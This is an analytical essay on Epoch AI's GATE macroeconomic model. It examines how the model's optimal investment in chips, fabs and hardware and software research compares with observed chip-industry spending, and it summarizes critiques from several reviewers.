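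GATE's formula does not fit this record well. Including replacements, the formula implies that growth of 2.3-fold a year would cost at least 12 times list price. But Epoch AI based the list price on a 30,000-dollar H100 sold in a rapidly growing market, so it already included any premium buyers were paying for scarce chips. GATE adds its friction on top of that price.

The formula may become more realistic once AI uses most of the advanced wafers. Davidson suspected that AI chip production could grow quickly because AI chips were displacing other chips, and thought growth might slow once AI chips made up most of the market. After that, making more AI chips would require more fabs, and a model without a fab budget would omit one of the most important investment decisions.

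*GATE* acknowledges that its adjustment costs may not fully capture constraints such as advanced chip manufacturing, and suggests that future versions include them explicitly. Greenblatt credited GATE with showing how investors use AI revenue to build fabs, but the model's formula shows only that rapid expansion is expensive.

### How a fab budget would change the split

A two-period example shows what separate investment in fabs would add. Suppose an industry has 100 dollars to spend now, and its fabs can make 100 chips per period at a dollar each. A dollar spent on fabs adds capacity for three more chips in the next period. Ten dollars of research makes the next period's chips 20 percent better. By the next period, 30 percent of the chips bought now will have failed. The industry will then have enough money to buy every chip its fabs can make.

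Measured in units of one present-day chip, four possible plans give:

| Spending now | Computing power bought now | New computing power next period | Total next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on chips | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| 90 on chips, 10 on research | 90 | 120 | 183 |
| 60 on chips, 40 on fabs | 60 | 220 | 262 |
| 60 on chips, 30 on fabs, 10 on research | 60 | 228 | 270 |

Without new fabs, ten dollars of research adds 20 units of computing power in the next period. Ten dollars of fabs adds 30, so the industry should start with fabs. Once it has spent 30 dollars on them, it can make 190 chips, and ten dollars of research adds 38 units. Research becomes the better use of the next ten dollars when planned capacity passes 150 chips. Spending the next ten dollars on research instead of a fourth round of fabs also saves money later, since the industry has to pay for only 190 chips in the next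 period instead of 220.

Fabs and research compete for the same money today, but more fabs make research more valuable because it then improves more chips. If GATE's planner expects to need far more computing power later, it can fund research or buy chips early, but it cannot build fabs in advance. Research in GATE therefore competes with one fewer use of money than it would in reality. Letting the planner fund fabs would probably delay some research spending until new capacity was on the way and make research more valuable after that.

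How much to build in advance also depends on how certain the industry is of future demand. If buyers want only 100 chips in the next period, the plan that spent 40 dollars on fabs provides 142 units in total, less than if the industry had spent everything on chips. The plan with 10 dollars of research and no new fabs still provides 183 units, because research improves the chips that buyers would have bought anyway.

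## What the optimized runs recommend and how they respond to changes

With its default settings, GATE's planner spends about a quarter of gross world product (GWP) on AI in the first year. In their June 2025 commentary for Epoch AI, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho put the best investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of GWP. That is 50 times the 500 billion dollars announced for OpenAI's Stargate project to build AI infrastructure.

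The launch post for *GATE* gives two lower figures. It says that 20 percent of output goes to AI development immediately, and that investment in the world's supply of computing may exceed 10 percent of GWP, about 50 times the current level. The 10 percent figure does not conflict with the totals of 20 and 24 percent, because it is a lower bound with no year attached and covers only chips, factories and data centers, while the totals cover AI development as a whole. Epoch AI has not explained why the total rose from 20 percent in March to 24 percent in June.

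### What the planner gives up, and for what

An investment of this size would absorb most of the world's savings, which *GATE* puts at 27 percent of GWP. Replacing worn-out ordinary capital already takes about all of those savings, because 6.5 percent of a 450-trillion-dollar stock wears out each year. If the planner kept total saving at 27 percent of GWP and put 24 percent into AI, ordinary capital would shrink by almost 6 percent in a year and output would fall by about 2 percent. If it made the same AI investment but maintained ordinary capital, consumption would fall from 73 to about 49 percent of output. According to the launch post, the planner moves substantial resources from ordinary capital to computing long before AI produces much in return.

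Epoch AI explains the total by the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. If full automation is ten years away and the interest rate is 5 percent, bringing it forward by one year is worth about 30 trillion dollars today. An investment of 25 trillion dollars would therefore pay for itself if it brought automation forward by ten months.

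The same argument is weaker at the interest rates implied by GATE's growth. If the economy and pay both grow by 23 percent a year, the planner's interest rate is about 38 percent, and a one-year head start is worth about 11 trillion dollars. The 25 trillion dollars would then have to bring automation forward by more than two years to be worth spending.

The 50 trillion also measures what investors could earn, while the planner gains only from extra output. If AI takes over a worker's pay without raising output, income just moves from the worker to investors. The gain from extra output can be much larger than investors' earnings. Under GATE's production function, going from 10 to 80 percent automation could multiply output about twelvefold, even with no additional ordinary capital, if digital workers were plentiful and displaced people moved to the remaining tasks.

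### How the total probably divides

Epoch AI has not published figures for the split between compute spending, hardware research and software research. *GATE* includes illustrative graphs of how investment and research change over time, but its text doesn't give the amount each use receives in the first year.

The balance rule gives order-of-magnitude estimates. Those below divide $26 trillion, or 24 percent of GATE's starting GWP, and assume an interest rate of 38 percent. They allow for the faster progress that larger research budgets would bring.

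| Use | GATE's starting figure | Estimate if compute spending then stays flat | Estimate if it then grows by 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $0.2 trillion | $18 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Hardware research | $0.1 trillion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Software research | $0.005 trillion | $6 trillion | $5 trillion |

On these estimates, compute spending is roughly two-thirds of the total, or about 15 percent of GWP, which is consistent with the launch post's "may exceed 10 percent." Hardware research is between a tenth and a fifth of the total. The software figures are the least reliable, because such a large budget would bring software close to its ceiling within a few years, and the rule does not handle that well.

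The planner raises research budgets far beyond the conditions GATE's equations were fitted to. Spending on hardware research would rise to 20 to 50 times its starting level, yet *H* would grow by only 43 to 47 percent a year instead of 27.5 percent. Spending on software research would rise about a thousandfold. Epoch AI based its starting figure for software on 50,000 researchers paid 100,000 dollars each. With GATE's elasticity of 0.35, a thousand times the budget buys about 11 times as much research labor, so each researcher would cost about 9 million dollars a year.

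Most of the compute budget would go to the extra cost of expanding quickly. Under *GATE*'s cost formula, with its starting stock of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the planner's 17 trillion dollars would add about 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would cost 49 billion dollars at list price. Spending 200 billion dollars would add about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, so the planner would be spending 85 times as much for a little less than four times the added computing power.

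The planner can justify this because the extra computing power brings automation closer and makes the next year's expansion cheaper. But the dollar total is a poor measure of how many more chips the world should have. If Epoch AI had not divided its estimate of the starting stock by ten, spending $17 trillion would add only about five times as much computing power as spending $200 billion.

### Why the R&D wedge barely matters

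Companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries, so they might reasonably invest less than the planner. To test this explanation, Epoch AI turned on the R&D wedge, which makes the planner undervalue research, and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The commentary gives the settings for one run, which used a wedge of 10, slightly above the default of 8.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wedge shrinks the apparent research budget and not the benefits themselves. A planner with a wedge of ξ behaves like a company that keeps a share ξ^−λ of the benefits, which is much more than 1/ξ. Holding the value of better chips and the difficulty of further progress constant, the chosen budgets are proportional to

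$$\xi^{-\lambda/(1-\lambda)} \ \text{with the wedge}, \qquad \xi^{-1/(1-\lambda)} \ \text{if the company keeps a share } 1/\xi$$

For wedges within the range that GATE allows, this gives:

| Wedge | Share of benefits the planner acts as if it keeps | Cut in research budget | Cut if a company really kept only 1/wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 11% | 55% |
| 8 | 75% | 29% | 91% |
| 10 | 72% | 31% | 93% |
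| 20 | 66% | 39% | 97% |

Even the largest permitted wedge represents a company that keeps two-thirds of the value of its research. To model a company that keeps an eighth, users would have to set the wedge to about 2.8 million.

The wedge has a modest effect on the research budget because λ is low. If λ were 0.4, its value before Epoch AI adjusted for rising pay, a wedge of 8 would cut the budget by 75 percent. Epoch AI's documentation says that a wedge of 5 cuts research investment "by 1/5th," which probably means that it divides the investment by five. However, a wedge of 5 reduces the planner's budget by about 23 percent, which is closer to the literal reading of a one-fifth cut.

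The derivative printed in *GATE* omits a factor of 1/ξ, and the online documentation still omitted it in December 2026. Epoch AI's finding that total investment stayed nearly the same with a wedge of 10 suggests that the mistake is only in the text. Under the printed formula, the planner would have wanted ten times as much research, which would have noticeably changed total investment.

The wedge also leaves chip purchases untouched. If research makes up about a third of the total, a 31 percent cut in research would reduce AI investment from 24 to between 21 and 22 percent of GWP. Epoch AI describes a smaller change. The planner may have moved some of the research money into chips, which are worth buying sooner when chips improve more slowly. Research may also be a smaller part of the total than the balance rule suggests.

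A wedge that reduced the benefits themselves by a factor of 10 would have a larger effect, but it still would not explain the whole difference. If it cut research by 93 percent and left compute spending unchanged, investment would still be about 16 or 17 percent of GWP. This calculation supports Epoch AI's conclusion that uncaptured benefits from research cannot explain the whole difference better than Epoch AI's own test does.

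However, part of the compute budget goes to training, which, like research, benefits other people and whose cost developers may be unable to recover. GATE's planner counts the full benefit of training whatever the wedge. If the wedge also applied to training, compute spending could fall too, possibly by a lot.

### What doubt about automation does

Investors may also invest less because they are unsure whether AI can take over most work. Epoch AI combined a wedge of 10 with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks. This reduced initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of GWP, or roughly 16 trillion dollars. Since the wedge alone had almost no effect, most of the reduction must come from the uncertainty or from its interaction with the wedge. The commentary gives no figure for uncertainty alone.

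If automation stopped at 30 percent, the planner would lose most of the expected gain, and much of the early spending on computing power would have been wasted. Going from 10 to 30 percent automation raises output by only about half, under the same generous assumptions that gave a twelvefold increase at 80 percent.

The planner also has to spend a great deal before it can find out which possibility is true. In *GATE*, the two look identical until AI can do 30 percent of tasks, which requires raising capability roughly 5,000-fold from its starting level. Once AI passes 30 percent, the planner is certain of full automation, so its caution affects the early years most.

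Risk aversion adds to this caution. If automation stops early, people will be poorer than if it succeeds, so an extra dollar will matter more to them. They will also have given up consumption for computing power they do not need. The planner therefore gives this outcome more weight than its 50 percent probability.

Even so, halving the chance of full automation cuts investment by less than half. Actual investors could be much more doubtful than this. They might give full automation a 5 percent chance, or doubt that AI could do physical work without expensive robots. Epoch AI has not published results for such beliefs, so the test does not show how much doubt would bring the planner's spending down to current levels.

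Epoch AI's third optional brake prevents workers whose tasks AI takes over from moving to the remaining tasks. Going from 10 to 50 percent automation then raises output by up to 1.8 times instead of 2.6 times. With all three brakes on, the economy still grows by more than 30 percent a year around the time of full automation. The commentary reports growth rates for this combination but no investment total.

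### Underinvestment or a faulty model

Epoch AI takes the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Potlogea and Ho argue that if GATE is even close to right, current investment is too cautious and people who call it a bubble are mistaken. But they admit they cannot identify the main reason for the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending.

The GATE paper suggests several possible reasons besides uncaptured benefits and doubt about automation. Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or to tax unusually high profits. They may avoid bets whose odds they cannot estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy each other. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

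These explanations have different implications. If companies believe in the returns but cannot capture them, a subsidy could raise welfare. If investors have good reason to doubt that AI will automate most work, they are right to spend less than a planner who is certain of it. If GATE leaves out something important, such as the cost of robots, its planner overspends.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a 2025 podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin concentrated on the last possibility. Both put the odds of growth as fast as the 23 percent that GATE projects for 2027 at roughly one in a thousand. Such growth would require rapid gains across nearly the whole economy, including mining, cleaning and housing. Epoch AI also considers the figure extremely unlikely, so the disagreement is about how much people can still learn from the rest of the model.

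Benzell said that the most important step, from computing power to automated tasks, had little justification. *GATE* does little to address this criticism. Epoch AI says its estimates are highly uncertain, both for how much training AI needs to start automating new tasks and for how much it needs to automate all of them. Raising the second estimate would make full automation more distant and more expensive, which could considerably change the best investment today.

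He also objected that GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, although some pairs of tasks depend on each other much more than others. Fradkin gave an example of how automating a task can add little to output. Software now produces the podcast's transcripts, but the hosts would probably have had no transcripts without it, so the automation freed nobody for other work. In GATE, by contrast, automating a task by default frees the people who did it to work on the remaining tasks.

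Benzell is less convincing when he complains that he did not know where the starting assumption that AI can do 10 percent of tasks came from. *GATE*'s appendix gives two sources. One is the share of world output spent on computing, which implies 10 percent when put through GATE's equations. The other is an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the balance of tasks in production changed by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017. Neither measures what AI can do today, so they support the number only loosely.

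### Golub on taxes, subsidies and harm

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub thought the taxes and subsidies he recommended would be easy to add and could have large effects on timelines. Epoch AI could also use them to test separately what happens when companies face a tax on chip purchases, receive a subsidy for research, or keep only part of their benefits. The R&D wedge cannot separate these cases.

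Golub doubts whether companies do too little research, partly because AI could cause harm, such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. Companies don't fully account for the benefits that other people get from their research, which leads them to invest too little, or for these harms, which leads them to invest too much. If a company keeps an eighth of the benefits of its research, and harm to other people cancels the other seven-eighths, it chooses the right budget for society without any subsidy.

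GATE does not include such harm, so the 25 trillion dollars is the best investment only if AI development causes none. Epoch AI acknowledged this in the June commentary and said readers should weigh the case for more investment against AI's negative effects on others, but it did not add those effects to the model.

Golub's other main concern was that GATE keeps the relationship between human and AI work fixed. An AI that handles routine tasks for an experienced employee makes that employee more valuable, but a more capable AI could later supervise or replace the same person. The value of automation, and therefore the best time to invest, may change as AI improves. The paper now lists this limitation and cites the research Golub recommended, but the model still uses a single constant for the relationship.

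### Greenblatt on faster research and factories

In his review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt thought the model might be too conservative. He could not tell how it handled AI systems that become better at research as developers train them with more computing power. He was also unsure whether AI could change how quickly companies build fabs, either by automating construction or, once far more capable than people, by bypassing the existing chip industry. As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people, which he considered a fatal flaw.

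GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the future Greenblatt considered most likely. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper, and said he did not know whether changing some settings would have met his objections. But his main point about research fits GATE's equations, in which research depends on money and no separate term allows AI researchers to replace human ones. *GATE* argues that measuring research by its total cost can represent both human and automated research, since users can raise or lower λ. However, a fixed λ cannot rise as AI takes over the work.

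This affects the split of investment as well as the total. GATE's low λ partly reflects rising pay for scarce researchers. If developers could run more AI researchers instead of hiring more people, a larger budget would buy more research, and the planner would probably spend a larger share on research.

Faster fab construction could raise or lower total investment. If AI halved GATE's timescale for expanding production from two years to one, the computing power that costs 17 trillion dollars in the first year would cost about 3 trillion. The planner might then spend less, or it might buy so much more computing power at the lower price that it spends more, so a more optimistic view of AI does not necessarily lead to a larger ideal budget.

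In the June commentary, Epoch AI replied to general criticisms of GATE. Skeptics say it ignores robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers say it underestimates how quickly AI could improve itself. Potlogea and Ho accepted that the model cannot represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent. They also noted that GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, and that including it would probably make growth faster.

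Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason to take the results seriously while staying only moderately confident. That is reasonable for the broad question of whether AI could greatly accelerate growth, but it supports the investment figure less, because errors in opposite directions may not cancel out. Omitting robots makes the reward look larger and closer than it is, whereas omitting AI researchers mainly makes research look less productive than it might become.

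Interest rates provide some evidence about which explanation is right. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so a widely expected boom should raise interest rates before it arrives. *GATE* notes that a version of the model with markets could be checked against such prices early on. With consumption growing by 23 percent a year, the planner's interest rate is about 38 percent above inflation, while governments borrow at a small fraction of that rate. If most investors expected GATE's default future but could not profit from AI research, rates should be much higher than they are. Low rates suggest that most investors do not expect that future, though they could be wrong.

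## Observed budgets and the realism of modeled chip research

The chip industry spends roughly 130 billion dollars a year on research, so GATE's starting figure of 100 billion is about right. The models later reach far larger budgets. The takeoff model's cap is more than eight times today's spending, and GATE's planner probably exceeds that cap in its first year. Actual research budgets have also grown, but much more slowly than purchases of AI hardware.

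### What chip companies and their customers spend

The South Korean research firm CEO Score compared the 2025 budgets of ten large chip companies, and The Asia Business Daily's *Spent More in Crisis* published many of the results. The table converts them at 1,420 won to the dollar, about the average rate for 2025. AMD's research budget is for 2024 and comes from Slashdot's *Intel Outspends Rivals In R&D*. The Nvidia row shows four times the company's figures for the quarter that ended in July 2026 (Nvidia (2026)).

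| Company | Research | Share of revenue | Factories and equipment | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (mid-2026 rate) | $28.2 billion | 7.3% | $10.7 billion | 2.8% |
| Samsung (whole company) | $26.6 billion | 11.3% | $36.8 billion | 15.6% |
| Intel | $13.8 billion | 26.1% | $14.6 billion | 27.7% |
| TSMC (estimated split) | $6.9 billion | 6% | $42 billion | 34% |
| AMD | $6.5 billion | 23.4% (2025) | owns no fabs | – |
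| SK hynix | $4.6 billion | 6.7% | $20.1 billion | 29.4% |

For TSMC, CEO Score's total of 49 billion dollars combines research and factories. TechSpot put TSMC's research budget at 6.36 billion dollars in 2024, up 8.8 percent from the year before, and the split assumes that it grew at the same rate in 2025. Two other companies in the survey fit the pattern. The chip designer Broadcom spent 17.2 percent of its revenue on research, and the memory maker Micron spent 52.6 percent on research and factories together.

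Samsung's figures include spending on phones and appliances. The analysis firm TechInsights put the company's chip research at only 9.5 billion dollars in 2024, according to Particle.news' *Samsung’s 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings*. The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026) gives a lower dollar total for Samsung than the table because it converted at a weaker won.

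The four fab owners in the table invested about 114 billion dollars in factories and equipment, which is close to what the whole industry spends on research. Buyers of AI hardware spend about ten times as much. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast AI infrastructure spending of more than 1.3 trillion dollars for 2026. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia's data center business sold 107.6 billion dollars' worth of products, including 60.1 billion to "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that rate, these customers spend about 240 billion dollars a year with Nvidia.

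### Where the 100 billion dollars comes from

*GATE* extrapolates from Intel's 2022 research budget of 17.5 billion dollars to 100 companies. Its list also includes 5.47 billion at TSMC, 5.3 billion at Nvidia, 5 billion at AMD and 3.4 billion at ASML, but only Intel's figure enters the calculation. The assumed pattern, in which the company ranked *n*th spends 1/*n* as much as the leader, is a Zipf distribution, and it gives a total of

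$$17.5 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{100}\right) \approx 17.5 \times 5.19 \approx 91 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Around its rounded figure of 100 billion, Epoch AI allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

Industry surveys support the total. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) puts Intel's 2023 research spending at 16 billion dollars, or 16 percent of the industry's, which implies a total of about 100 billion. For 2024, Particle.news reports that the 20 largest spenders accounted for 98.7 billion dollars, or about 96 percent of the industry's research spending, which implies a total of about 103 billion.

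The assumed distribution fits less well. In a Zipf distribution starting from Intel's 2024 budget of 16.5 billion dollars, the second company would have spent 8.3 billion and the third 5.5 billion. Nvidia and Samsung actually spent about 12.5 and 9.5 billion. The top 20 would have spent 60 billion instead of nearly 99 billion, and the other 80 companies would have spent 26 billion instead of about 4 billion. GATE's method underestimates spending by large companies and overestimates spending by small ones, and the two errors largely cancel.

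The leader's share has also changed. Intel had 21 percent of a 56-billion-dollar total in 2014, according to Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015), and 16 percent in 2023. A Zipf distribution of 100 companies gives the leader 19 percent. By 2025 Nvidia had overtaken Intel. Repeating Epoch AI's calculation with Nvidia's mid-2026 rate of 28 billion dollars in first place would give a world total of about 146 billion.

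The survey totals probably miss some research, especially in China. TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026) reports that chip companies listed on China's mainland exchanges spent 107 billion yuan, or about 15 billion dollars, on research in 2025. That is several times the 4 billion dollars left in the survey's total for all companies worldwide outside the top 20. A few Chinese companies may be in the top 20, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

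A rough estimate of chip research spending in 2026 starts with the top 20 companies' 99 billion dollars and adds 15 billion for China. Nvidia's growth since 2024 adds about 16 billion, and Intel's cuts remove about 3 billion. The total is 127 billion, which excludes any growth at other companies. It may also exclude ASML and other equipment makers, which do not sell chips, so 130 billion is more likely to be too low than too high.

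### How much of it concerns AI chips

Only part of this research improves the chips that AI developers buy. AI chips, including memory and networking components, made up nearly a third of the 793 billion dollars in chip sales that Gartner recorded for 2025. If research spending were divided the same way, about 40 billion dollars a year would have gone to AI chips.

Nvidia's research spending gives a lower estimate. The company spent about 18.5 billion dollars on research in 2025, and its data center business brings in more than 90 percent of its revenue. Assigning research to data centers in proportion to revenue, and ignoring every other company, gives about 17 billion dollars. The true figure depends on how one treats work that benefits several products, such as a better manufacturing process at TSMC, which improves phone processors as well as AI chips. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor revenue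 grew 21% in 2025, Nvida leads the market* (2026) reports that the fast memory AI processors need accounted for 23 percent of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

Even the lower estimate is several times the "few billion dollars" that Davidson suggested for AI chip research in 2022. Nvidia's budget includes a lot of software, such as open AI models and programming tools, which GATE would count as software research or not at all.

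Starting from a narrow count of research spending (30 billion dollars) instead of a broad one (100 billion) would raise the research budget of GATE's planner by only about a fifth, because Epoch AI fits the productivity of research to the starting figure. But the gap between that budget and actual spending would grow roughly fourfold.

### One dollar in several budgets

GATE and the takeoff model treat research and chip purchases as separate budgets. In practice, chip buyers pay for much of the research, because the price of a chip has to cover it. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2026 show where each dollar of its revenue went:

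| Use | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Making the products | 25.0 |
| Research | 7.3 |
| Sales and administration | 1.4 |
| Operating profit | 66.2 |

The 25 cents go to TSMC for manufacturing the chips, to memory makers for memory, and to other companies for parts and assembly. Suppose that TSMC and SK hynix each receive 10 cents and all other suppliers share 5. At the ratios in the first table, TSMC spends 0.6 cents on research and 3.4 on factories and equipment, and SK hynix spends 0.7 on research and 2.9 on factories and equipment. Including Nvidia's own research, about 9 cents of the original dollar go to research and 6 cents to factories and equipment.

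The 6 cents go towards future production. Chipmakers also have to recover the cost of the fabs that made the current chips, which they spread over the fabs' working lives as depreciation. A chip's price therefore includes part of this cost, and the manufacturer's profit helps to build the next fabs. Large customers can make investment in new fabs safer by ordering in advance. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from 279 to 390 billion dollars, according to secwatch.observer. The higher figure is about three times what the world spends on chip research in a year.

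Adding up the models' budgets counts some money twice, because chip purchases fund part of chip research. GATE starts with 200 billion dollars of compute spending and 100 billion of hardware research. If the whole 200 billion went to Nvidia, and Nvidia spent its current share of revenue on research, it would pay for about 15 billion dollars of that research. This overlap hardly affects the total.

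A larger problem is that GATE treats profit as a resource cost. Its planner pays $30,000 for an H100 as if making it used up $30,000 worth of labor and materials. At Nvidia's current margins, making $30,000 worth of products costs about $7,500. Most of the rest is profit, which moves money from buyers to shareholders without using anything up. A planner who could buy at production cost would start with four times the hardware price-performance that GATE assumes, a gain that would take five years at GATE's initial rate of progress.

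Some of this profit reflects scarcity, which a planner could not remove by paying less, but GATE's cost of rapid expansion already accounts for scarcity. A lower starting price would make any given number of chips less expensive, so research to improve them would save less. But it would also encourage the planner to buy many more chips, which would increase the savings from research.

Because of the overlap, the two budgets also tend to rise and fall together. Intel cut its research from 17.5 billion dollars in 2022 to about 13.8 billion in 2025, and lost 18.8 billion dollars in 2024. A fall in AI chip sales could force similar cuts elsewhere. Nvidia has more room to avoid cuts, because its operating profit is nine times its research budget. The takeoff model does not link research to chip sales, so its research budget would keep growing by 17 percent a year even if sales collapsed.

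Nvidia's research budget in turn helps pay for chips in other companies' data centers, including some of Nvidia's own chips. An Nvidia filing on Boardroom Alpha lists $26 billion in multi-year cloud computing agreements as of October 2025, more than twice the figure three months earlier. Nvidia uses the computing power partly for its own research and partly for a cloud service it sells.

### Modeled and actual budgets

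Chip research has fallen well behind purchases of AI hardware since GATE's starting date:

| | Chip research | AI compute spending | Research per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's starting values | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion | 50 cents |
| World in 2026 | $0.13 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 10 cents |
| Takeoff model, both caps | $1.1 trillion | $11 trillion | 10 cents |
| GATE's first year, estimated | $2–5 trillion | $16–18 trillion | 11–31 cents |

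Gartner's category of AI infrastructure may be broader than GATE's compute spending, so the fall from 50 to 10 cents is approximate. But Nvidia's accounts also show research spending falling as a share of revenue, from 9.2 to 7.3 percent in the year to July 2026, because its research budget grew by 64 percent and its revenue by 106 percent.

In the takeoff model, the ratio of research to compute spending falls by only about 5 percent a year after wake-up. At that rate, research spending would take about three decades to fall from 50 to 10 cents per dollar of compute spending. Davidson expected chip research and chip purchases to grow at similar rates once investors recognized AI's potential. So far, investors have put most of the extra money into buying chips.

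Research spending across the chip industry has grown more slowly than Davidson's 17 percent rule. Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021) gives a world total of 68.4 billion dollars for 2020. Spending grew to 103 billion in 2024, a rise of about 11 percent a year, or between 5 and 6 percent after inflation. Davidson's rule refers to real inputs, so the inflation-adjusted rate is the one to compare with it. That rate is close to the 4 percent that his model assumes before wake-up.

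More recent growth has been faster but uneven. TechSpot reports that the top 20 companies spent 17 percent more in 2024 than in 2023, which nearly matches the rule before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia accounted for a large part of the increase. Its budget rose from 5.3 billion dollars in GATE's list to 18.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia numbers its fiscal years about one year ahead of the calendar, so the first figure could cover mainly 2021, which would mean growth of 37 percent a year, or mainly 2022, which would mean 52 percent. Intel, TSMC and AMD together spent only 5 percent more in 2024 than in 2022, less than inflation over the same period.

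Companies have also slowed the growth of research costs in the past by collaborating and merging. Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, recalls warning some 20 years ago that chip research was growing by 12 percent a year while sales grew by 6 percent. He predicted that research and engineering would take 40 percent of sales by 2020 if nothing changed. Research now takes about 15 percent of sales, but Hutcheson sees little room for further mergers because so few companies still develop the most advanced processes. Sales are now growing fast enough to pay for larger research budgets, but sustained 17 percent growth in research would require sales to keep up.

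The takeoff model caps chip research spending at 1 percent of GWP, or about 1.1 trillion dollars. That is 55 percent of the roughly 2 trillion that Davidson says the world spends on all research, of which chip research now takes between 6 and 7 percent. If chip research reached the cap without taking money from other fields, total research spending would rise to about 3 trillion dollars, and chips would account for 37 percent of it. The higher cap of 3 percent of GWP exceeds the world's current spending on all research.

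GATE's planner is even more extreme. Estimates of its first-year research budget range from 2 to 5 trillion dollars, which is 15 to 38 times current spending. These estimates depend on the planner's enormous chip purchases, but the balance rule can also be applied to the purchases companies actually make. With GATE's parameters, 5 percent interest and chip purchases held at 1.3 trillion dollars, the rule gives a research budget of about 520 billion, four times the actual figure. The rule would match actual spending if the interest rate were about 34 percent, or if the companies that pay for research kept only a quarter of the savings. Both calculations count all chip research, including work on chips for phones and cars. Counting only research on AI chips would make the gap several times larger.

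### Engineers set the limit on real research

The industry could spend a trillion dollars a year on chip research, but much of it would go into higher pay. With GATE's elasticity of 0.35, raising today's budget to the cap in Davidson's takeoff model would buy about 2.1 times as much research labor, at four times the cost per unit. The planner's 2 to 5 trillion dollars would buy three to four times as much labor as at GATE's starting point, at 7 to 13 times the cost per unit. To reach the takeoff model's cap in real inputs, the industry would need more than eight times its current number of researchers and amount of equipment.

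Taiwan spent 34.8 billion dollars on research in all fields in 2025, according to *Taiwan's R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025* (Chuang, 2026). The cap is more than 30 times that amount. Taiwan's research spending grew by 8.5 percent during the year, about half the rate in Davidson's rule, even though TSMC is based there and chips are in exceptional demand.

The supply of researchers also responds slowly to higher salaries. Chuang reports that engineers with master's degrees are the core of Taiwan's technology research workforce, and that academics consider locally trained doctoral students generally weaker at research. A master's degree usually takes five or six years of university, so school leavers attracted by today's high salaries will start work in the early 2030s. Until then, most extra researchers will have to come from other industries or countries.

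Equipment and computing power are easier to buy than experience, and Nvidia's cloud agreements show that a company can expand this part of its research quickly. Nvidia's total research budget has more than tripled in about four years. But Nvidia can hire from the rest of the industry, including from Intel as it shrinks, which the world as a whole cannot do. The 17 percent rule is therefore possible for a few years with determined recruitment and training, but research spending could not jump to several trillion dollars within a year unless most of the money went to higher pay.

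### Who would pay

Nvidia could afford to spend far more on research. It reported returning 28.1 billion dollars to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, three times its total operating expenses of 9.2 billion. Its remaining authorization to buy back shares, about 227 billion dollars, exceeds what the whole industry will spend on research this year.

Nvidia might prefer buybacks because, by GATE's research equation, extra research may not earn back its cost. If Nvidia added a billion dollars to a world research budget of 130 billion for one year, chips would become about 0.03 percent better than otherwise. If it could raise its prices by the full value of the improvement, it would earn an extra 127 million dollars a year on data center sales of 430 billion. That gain would fade as general progress caught up. Discounted at 5 percent, it would be worth about 1.3 billion dollars, but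 at 12 percent, which is closer to what investors expect from a chip company, it would be worth less than 800 million.

Under GATE's assumptions, if sales stay flat, the company that gains most from better AI chips is already spending about as much on research as it should. But if sales doubled again and stayed there, extra research would pay for itself even at 12 percent. If λ were 0.4, the research would be worth nearly three times as much.

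Competition gives chip designers another motive to spend on research. A designer that falls a generation behind can lose most of its customers, so it may spend more than the improvement itself is worth. Golub made this point about markets in which one winner takes most of the sales. This motive may explain why AMD, which has a much smaller share of the AI market, spends 23 percent of its revenue on research while Nvidia spends 7 percent.

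Governments can also change the incentive. According to TrendForce, the Chinese AI chip designer Moore Threads spent about half of its revenue on research in the first quarter of 2026, and its rival MetaX spent 45 percent, as Beijing pushed for self-sufficiency in chips. Some of this work probably repeats what Nvidia already knows, so it adds more to the world's research spending than to the performance of the best chips. In the models, however, every dollar adds to the same body of knowledge.

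None of the large buyers has as strong a motive to fund chip research as GATE's planner does. An improvement in Nvidia's chips benefits all its customers. Hyperscale customers account for 56 percent of Nvidia's data center sales, so if they were five companies of equal size, each would receive about 11 percent of the savings. A buyer that designs chips for its own data centers keeps all the savings on those chips, but only while it uses them in large numbers.

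### What an unrealistic budget does to the forecast

In GATE, a large error in the research budget has a small effect on progress. A tenfold increase in the budget raises the growth of *H* by only about ten percentage points a year. Ignoring the growing difficulty of research, ten years of this faster growth would make chips 2.8 times as good as they would otherwise have been, a gain of 0.45 orders of magnitude. GATE's measure of AI capability has to rise by about 8.3 orders of magnitude from its starting point before AI can do every task, and the extra research would contribute about a twentieth of that.

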